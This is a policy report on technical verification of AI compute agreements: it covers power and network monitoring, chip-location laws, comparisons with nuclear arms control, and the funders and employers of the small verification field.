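Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation could be consistent with a machine's power record. In the worst case, on Nvidia A100 chips, it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the record ruled out nothing. The figure fell to about 6 per cent when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. Power readings could therefore be useful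 as part of a system of inspection, but a treaty could not rely on them alone. Metering a whole building would need far fewer sensors than metering every chip, but the readings would combine the power used for AI work with the building's fixed overhead and electrical noise (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

Network taps are less advanced. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway for all data entering and leaving a data centre, but they have not built one. The gateway would compute hashes of the data, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the original but do not reveal it. The verifier would receive only the hashes. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Glass splitters in the cables would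 let the owner see everything the verifier received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

Random checks mean that the verifier need not examine everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the centre handled. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest parts. Their design would make it hard to get a forbidden model out of the building unnoticed, provided that inspectors had made sure data could not leave another way. It would not stop anyone from training such a model inside.

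### Chip location in Congress and in Abu Dhabi

The first rules on chip location will probably concern smuggling rather than arms control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers in other countries from passing chips on. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026).

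Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ on how much it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional press release, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology. The difference comes from the committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but the mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". In November 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to add the bill to the annual defence act.

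People also disagree about whether remote tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Congress was in a similar position over missile defence, where the people who knew most about the equipment also had an interest in the answer. An independent chip engineer could have tested the claim and published the result.

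G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has volunteered to accept checks. In February 2026 it announced plans to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, told Congress that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify who was using the chips. He said this could give American officials "total transparency" about improper access, according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

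The announcement described only a plan, and Helberg was defending a policy of selling chips to the United Arab Emirates, so his praise is weak evidence that the framework works. G42's position does suggest why a company might agree to checks, since it had recently received approval to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips and wanted to keep Washington's confidence. China would have less reason to accept such terms from a country that is trying to deny it the same chips. The useful next step for a funder would be to get an outside engineer into one of G42's data centres, with permission to publish what the system can and cannot detect.

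### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips are most like fissile material at the manufacturing stage, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could monitor that supply chain more easily than every data centre. But the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from decade to decade. A limit on computation would therefore need regular revision, and a funder should expect to pay for the analysis behind each revision.

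In both fields, a state declares its facilities and inspectors compare the list with what they find. Baker and colleagues borrow the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident cameras and its practice of checking a building's design, which would reveal a hidden room full of chips. In accounting for chip-hours, as for plutonium, a small percentage error at a large site can hide a large amount. An error of 5 per cent at a data centre with 580,000 chips could hide the work of 29,000 chips.

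An AI inspector, like a warhead inspector, has to confirm a fact without learning a secret. For AI, the secret is the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the methods used to train it. A thief who copies the weights has a working product, whereas a state that steals a warhead design still has to build the bomb. But AI experts have more ways to protect the secret. A hash, which has no equivalent for warheads, commits the owner to its data without disclosing it. A secure computer could also run an agreed test and release only "pass" or "fail".

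Nuclear experts have their clearest advantage over compute verification experts in independent measurement. The Soviet crew of the *Slava* could have blocked the warhead's gamma rays but could not have changed their energies. A chip's power draw, by contrast, depends on software that the owner can rewrite, so experts may disagree about what a power reading means even when the sensors are accurate.

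Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a general argument from this difference in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They cite a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. They argue that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm against an objective standard, whereas AI has no equivalent way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

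The usual reply, that AI also depends on physical things, is correct. A state cannot carry out the 10^26 run without tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity to power them, and an outsider can count the chips and meter the electricity. But Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with what a military AI system might do, and an outsider cannot learn that by counting chips, because twenty-nine thousand chips might be forecasting the weather.

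Their standard is also stricter than the one for nuclear inspectors, who count warheads without predicting whether anyone will fire them. Governments limited warheads because they had agreed that fewer would be safer. To limit computation, they would similarly need to agree that very large training runs are dangerous enough to restrict. Baker and colleagues accept that experts still have to work out which technical rules would reduce the risk. The reply that chips are physical objects therefore works fairly well for locating chips and limiting training runs, but Fujimoto and Benz's objection remains strong for tests of what a model will do.

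### Who has the skills

Chip designers know what a security feature can do and whether a manufacturer has built it as promised. Most of them work for companies such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei, or for their suppliers, so they cannot act as independent experts on their employers' products. A funder would have to recruit people who have left these companies, or academic engineers who understand recent chips.

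Baker and colleagues consider experience in computer security research, including cryptography, especially useful. Universities and technology companies employ people with this experience, but the problem is new to many of them. Security engineers usually assume they can trust somebody, such as the chip's maker or the company that runs the data centre. A verifier has to assume that all of these parties might be colluding to deceive it on a government's orders. Several specialists whom Baker and colleagues interviewed remarked on this difference.

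Data-centre engineers, many of whom work for the large cloud companies, know where the cables run, how much power each machine should draw and which measurements would disrupt the work. Knowledge of inspection practice comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency and from government laboratories such as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Fujimoto and Benz work. Because the laboratory is connected with government, a funder looking for independent critics may have to hire people after they leave such posts, though the connection does not make Fujimoto and Benz wrong.

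The researchers who already work on compute verification are spread thinly across several institutions. Baker, Kulp and a co-author were at RAND, a large American research institute, and their other co-authors were at Bristol University and a new institute for AI verification. Scher and Thiergart wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is also affiliated with MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, as are some of Cankaya's group. Cankaya's co-authors also include people from the non-profit SaferAI and RWTH Aachen University. As in nuclear work, the same names recur. Baker, for example, co-wrote both the survey of six layers and the later study of power readings.

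Inspection experience is probably the easiest of these skills for a funder to overlook, because it produces few papers and no devices. Cankaya's gateway works only if somebody has checked every cable in the building, and Kimpson's probe works only if somebody has confirmed that the operator ran nothing else during the first recording. Under the Chip Security Act, "periodic" audits would suffice, and an owner with something to hide could prepare for them. An experienced inspector would probably have asked for unannounced audits.

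## Who funds technical AI governance, and how the support compares

About 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, a count that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls optimistic. Philanthropists gave several hundred million dollars to AI safety as a whole in 2025, but they set aside very little of it for verification. The available grants are mostly shorter than those MacArthur once gave to arms control scientists.

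### The funders and their terms

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It researches and recommends grants, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its open call for work on AI governance covered six areas, from law to company policy. One was technical AI governance, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists compute governance, model testing and the security of model weights as examples.

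A first grant under this call was typically worth $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient preferred applicants at established institutions, discouraged new organisations with broad aims, and set a higher standard for general support than for projects. The first form was meant to take an hour, and most applicants could expect an answer within a week.

By October 2024 staff were receiving more applications than they could handle and raised their standards, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*. Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026. It said it expected to give more to AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to look for important gaps themselves. This may produce better grants, but a chip engineer the staff have never met now finds it harder to reach them. Two programmes, for capacity building and for people changing careers, were still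 open in March 2026, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026).

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has offered the clearest example of funding for compute verification alone. It planned to give between $2 million and $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are devices or features in or around a chip that check or limit how the owner uses the chip. The funding call is undated, but its references suggest 2025. It sought prototypes that could locate a chip to within 100 to 500 kilometres, sensors that could recognise training, enclosures that would show tampering, and experts to attack all of these. Longview preferred devices that engineers could add to existing Nvidia chips. It aimed to deter owners who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, because a government that does not mind being caught could probably defeat any such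 device.

Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, offers larger grants for a different purpose. *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, published by Oregon State University, lists two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to more than $5 million, both for one to three years. Applications closed on 17 May 2026. The research was to explain why models learn goals their makers did not intend, improve tests of those models, and find ways to supervise systems more capable than people.

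The Foresight Institute, a smaller non-profit, awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year. Projects funded by its *Secure AI Grant* typically get between $10,000 and a little over $300,000. One of the programme's four areas is security technology, which includes cryptographic tools that might help a verifier. The programme caps overheads at 10 per cent of direct research costs, which many universities would find too low. Foresight is also changing the programme's focus, and it expected to fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

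The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and the institute put the total at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems cooperate, launched a $10 million funding call with another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as well as Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others (Hammond, 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

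| Funder | Money available | Typical grant | Compute verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million for AI safety in 2025 | $200,000 to $2 million a year for 1–2 years at first | Included, with no separate total |
| Longview Philanthropy | $2 million to $10 million in one round | Not stated | The whole round |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million for AI safety in 2025 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, for 1–3 years | Not among the aims |
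| Foresight Institute | $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Possible under security technology |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million in total | Not stated | Not among the aims |

### How little goes to verification

The 2025 figures for Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of eleven funders compiled in mid-2026. The bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million given in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2024 that philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risks from AI probably came to less than $200 million a year worldwide.

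The 2026 total is a forecast, and parts of it are weakly supported. The $350 million estimate for Longview comes from doubling what it appeared to have directed in the first half of the year. The forecast also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and made no AI safety grants in 2025.

None of these totals lists funding for verification separately. The SFF, a fund financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million through 89 grants in 2025. Tallinn's priorities include certifying data centres and building controls into hardware, but also AI for health care, and the bulletin does not break down the grants by priority.

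As a rough estimate, if each of the 50 people in IFP's count costs $300,000 a year, the whole field costs $15 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the expected giving for 2026. Philanthropy probably pays only part of that, because some of the 50 are likely to work for governments or companies. MacArthur alone used to give about $15 million a year for nuclear work of all kinds.

AI funders can spend heavily on one organisation. In July 2026 Observer reported that Coefficient had committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit studying how to align AI systems with human interests. The full amount would be at least sixteen times what Longview planned to spend on its entire hardware round.

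### What MacArthur and Ford fund now

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations. Its founding partners include MacArthur and Ford, which once paid for the arms control centres, and Packard, which supports the Federation of American Scientists. Almeida (2026) reports that the coalition has committed $500 million over five years.

Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first round, in which only $8 million had recipients. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, for purposes that include civil rights, accountability for AI's effects on workers, and journalism. Another $3 million went to a project that will ask communities, through public libraries, how they want to use and direct AI. The coalition kept the remaining $10 million for an open call that summer. None of the stated purposes mentions chips, data centres or verification.

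These foundations are worried about harms that people already experience, which inspectors measuring electrical current could do little to address. As a result, MacArthur's departure from nuclear work did not free up money for the nearest equivalent in AI. Nearly all the funding for that work comes from newer donors, many with fortunes from technology companies, who have no institutional experience of funding physicists.

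### Who employs the experts

RAND is the closest thing this field has to a long-established institution. Several of the leading researchers on compute verification have worked there, and it can afford specialists and has long-standing access to officials. But it also runs research centres for the US government, so a foreign government might not regard its experts as independent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines analysis with a strong position, much as the Union of Concerned Scientists does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on its Technical Governance Team, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties would not trust each other. Readers can judge the verification methods without supporting the agreement, but an official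 who opposes it may not read that far.

Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative hosts technical AI governance research. In 2025 it published *Verification for International AI Governance*, which finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Oxford's name probably helps with foreign readers, as the Princeton panel's mixed membership did.

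IFP is a Washington institute. Fist, its director of emerging technology policy, told Congress that it is non-partisan and aims to speed up scientific progress. Members who distrust arguments about catastrophe may be more willing to listen to a group with that aim. The Federation of American Scientists also now works on AI. In one proposal, it asked the government to make the security of AI systems a priority for federal research, including at the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

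The remaining employers have few counterparts in arms control. Start-ups such as Lucid Computing want to build verification equipment or services, and the British and American governments have AI institutes. The American institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | Nuclear arms control | Technical AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the experts | University groups, a membership group and Washington institutes, several of them over 50 years old | Think tanks, campaigning non-profits, university groups, start-ups and government institutes |
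| Length of grant | Often three to five years from MacArthur, with extensions; two from Carnegie | One or two years for a first Coefficient grant; one to three from Schmidt Sciences |
| Core support | A quarter of MacArthur's listed grants to the Princeton program | No published share; a higher bar than for projects at Coefficient |
| Career prospects | Few academic posts, so many trainees move to policy institutes | Strong demand from companies, uncertain prospects in universities |
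| Funders | Several, of which MacArthur provided between a third and almost a half before it left | Eleven on one list, of which Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters in 2025 |

The dependence on one funder is worse than it was in the nuclear field. Applications for Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer proposals than it had announced. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees nearly three years' warning, though Coefficient's grantees may have had more warning than its applicants did.

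If the other funders give what they expect to in 2026, Coefficient's share should fall to about 56 per cent of the listed total. Its recommendations also reach more than 20 other donors. That helps applicants get money, but donors who rely on the same staff for advice may all reject the same proposal.

A researcher who wants to stay in a university has to combine funding from several sources. In October 2026 a cryptographer was seeking money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, to make zero-knowledge proofs more efficient. These proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so they might show how much computation went into a model without exposing the model. According to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, the applicant had about $60,000 from Coefficient's career programme, but for other purposes.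 An appraisal posted with the application, written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, was mostly favourable but raised doubts about whether such proofs could ever be efficient enough for the largest models. Because this research is meant to check AI companies, a funder should not leave judging it to one of their models.

### What companies know, and what they pay

Arms control scientists could get some government secrets through freedom-of-information requests, but AI companies have no duty to answer them. In 2020 OpenAI published the design and training method of the model GPT-3, but companies now disclose much less. IFP gives the example of training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This technique has driven much recent progress, but people outside the companies have a poor understanding of how its results change with scale.

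An AI expert's knowledge goes out of date quickly. A physicist who left Los Alamos could advise on warheads for decades, but an engineer who left an AI company three years ago may not know how the company now divides work among its chips. A funder could pay people to leave companies for a year or two, but many would probably go back.

Companies also compete for the people a funder most wants. Longview noted that AI developers, worried about theft of their models, were hiring experts in hardware security. If such an expert costs $400,000 a year including overheads, Longview's round at its largest would pay for 25 years of work, or a team of eight for about three years. A $200,000 grant would pay for six months. The assumed cost is reasonable, since IFP's proposal for CAISI, with an $84 million budget and 184 staff, works out at about $457,000 per person, including equipment and all other costs.

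Like AI governance experts, physicists in arms control earned less than they might have elsewhere, and many stayed because they believed in the work. Some AI experts will stay for the same reason. But the arms control scientists struggled mainly to find permanent jobs, while a chip security expert can find one easily and has to keep turning such jobs down to stay in governance.

Company money for outside research is growing, mostly for AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees after calls for proposals on subjects such as biosecurity and the testing of AI agents (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Anthropic and Amazon Web Services helped pay for the British Alignment Project, and OpenAI and Microsoft also pledged money, according to a government statement reproduced by Granted AI.

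A pooled fund run by a public body is safer than a direct grant if the companies do not help choose the recipients. But arms control groups that refuse money from weapons makers set a stricter standard. An expert checking whether a company reported its training runs honestly would be hard to believe if that company funded the work, even indirectly.

Some company-linked money has nothing to do with technical governance. In December 2025, the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). Unrestricted grants on that scale would have let several verification groups hire permanent staff.

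### Start-ups as grantees

Funders differ in how readily they support businesses. Longview welcomed applications from them, and hoped to find organisations that could sell chip location as a service. Foresight accepts them if they can explain why they need a grant. Open Philanthropy expected its grants to projects inside companies to be "somewhat rare", for logistical reasons.

Warhead detectors never had much of a market, so universities and government laboratories built them. Chip-location technology could have many customers if Congress requires it for exports. A start-up can pay engineers salaries closer to industry's, build equipment that works outside a laboratory and stay in business after its grant ends.

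But the start-up would then profit from a finding that its product works and from a law that makes customers buy it. Before paying, a funder could require the company to publish the design, or at least to give rival engineers a working unit and let them publish any way they find to break it. Longview planned to fund that sort of attack, though it expected the attackers to coordinate closely with the designers. At least one team of attackers should have no connection with the designers.

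Longview also considered seeding a focused research organisation, a non-profit with full-time staff set up to solve one technical problem. The organisation would try to produce working chip-level guarantees within two to three years. Its seed grant would be $2 million to $10 million, the same range as the entire round. It could hire from industry without needing customers, but it would need new funding almost as soon as its first devices worked.

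### The pace of change

A method for finding large data centres could become obsolete before its designer publishes it, whereas a nuclear physicist's calculation about plutonium stays true for a long time. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 29,000 chips at the start of a researcher's two-year grant would need about 290 at the end.

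A five-year doctorate is therefore a risky way to answer a question about a particular limit on computation. It is better suited to training someone in cryptography or tamper detection, which would remain useful if the limit changed. Short grants suit urgent engineering, but a funder that offers nothing longer will have trouble getting people to learn the skills that engineering requires.

AI funders are at least quick. Manifund can complete a grant in days, so a verification group suddenly offered access to a data centre might now find money faster than NRDC did for its seismometers.

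### The demand in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. IFP judged that the letter lacked detailed reasons. IFP found some evidence that companies were approaching full automation, but thought the dangers and the value of slowing down were harder to measure.

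IFP nevertheless wanted the government to prepare, and in August published 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. The main verification recommendation is to create a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, that would decide what needs checking and by when, and then pay technical teams to build the tools. The consortium would also set up shared testing equipment, because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes tens of millions.

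The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious, each team would receive a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements about its use. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that somebody else had. This would be a blind trial, which neither of NRDC's experiments included. IFP acknowledges that no contest could match a national intelligence service. As evidence that prizes work, it cites a competition that paid out more than $4 million to speed up zero-knowledge proofs and made them 2 to 11 times faster on average, depending on the category.

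The other recommendations are for a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and better intelligence on where other countries keep their chips. IFP thanks Mauricio Baker, lead author of the survey of six verification layers, for comments on its draft. A verification researcher therefore partly informed its case for more spending on verification, which is natural in such a small field.

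In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) welcomed the ideas, saying they would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard". His support matters because the consortium would depend on companies donating equipment, though his praise does not commit Anthropic to anything.

Governments have asked for much less. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In mid-November VOA (2026) reported that a mechanism for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating. American officials also hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced systems.

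The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on minimum safeguards for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes Trump telling other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

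None of these accounts mentions a way to check what was agreed. Compute verification could not check the military promise, since counting chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. Exchanging test methods is closer to what technical experts could help with, and it could begin without inspectors. For now, funders of compute verification are paying for tools that company employees and researchers want, hoping that governments will want them later.

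### Who should pay?

IFP says its consortium could run on philanthropic money alone, but it favours government involvement because it thinks only the government may be able to get rival companies to cooperate closely. It also argues that officials know what an international agreement would have to check, and that their involvement would show they took the technology seriously. As a precedent, IFP cites Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance with the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, also call for a publicly backed programme, with its research open to all.

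The cost of equipment strengthens this argument. Few foundations would want to spend tens of millions of dollars on a computing cluster that will be out of date in a few years. But the US government, which paid for Vela, later kept its laboratory experts away from talks on dismantling warheads. A president who opposes international rules on AI could do the same, and researchers with no other funder would have to stop their work.

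AI companies could pay for the checks because they have the chips, the engineers and the money, and because they are the ones being checked. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a proposed American law that would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors. The auditors would examine whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own rules, but the draft did not require the company to act on their advice. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. If the licensing agency assigned the auditors and collected their fees from companies, companies could pay for audits without choosing their auditors.

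Prizes are another way to take company money while limiting the company's influence. Under American law, a federal agency may accept private money for a prize but may not give the donor special consideration in return.

Tuna bases her case for philanthropy on incentives. She told an audience at Stanford that companies have strong reasons to make AI powerful but no comparable reasons to make sure that people deploy it safely. Verification gives another reason for philanthropic funding, because two governments would have to trust the result. A Chinese official would have good grounds to distrust a device that an American agency had designed and American companies had built. IFP concedes in a footnote that American involvement might make other countries less confident in the technology, but thinks speed matters more.

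Private money would not remove that distrust by itself, since most of the donors are American too. But it could pay engineers from several countries to examine the same device and publish their findings, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials did for national stocks of uranium and plutonium. This review would cost far less than developing the device. It is also the work that governments and companies are least likely to fund, because the engineers might conclude that the device does not work.
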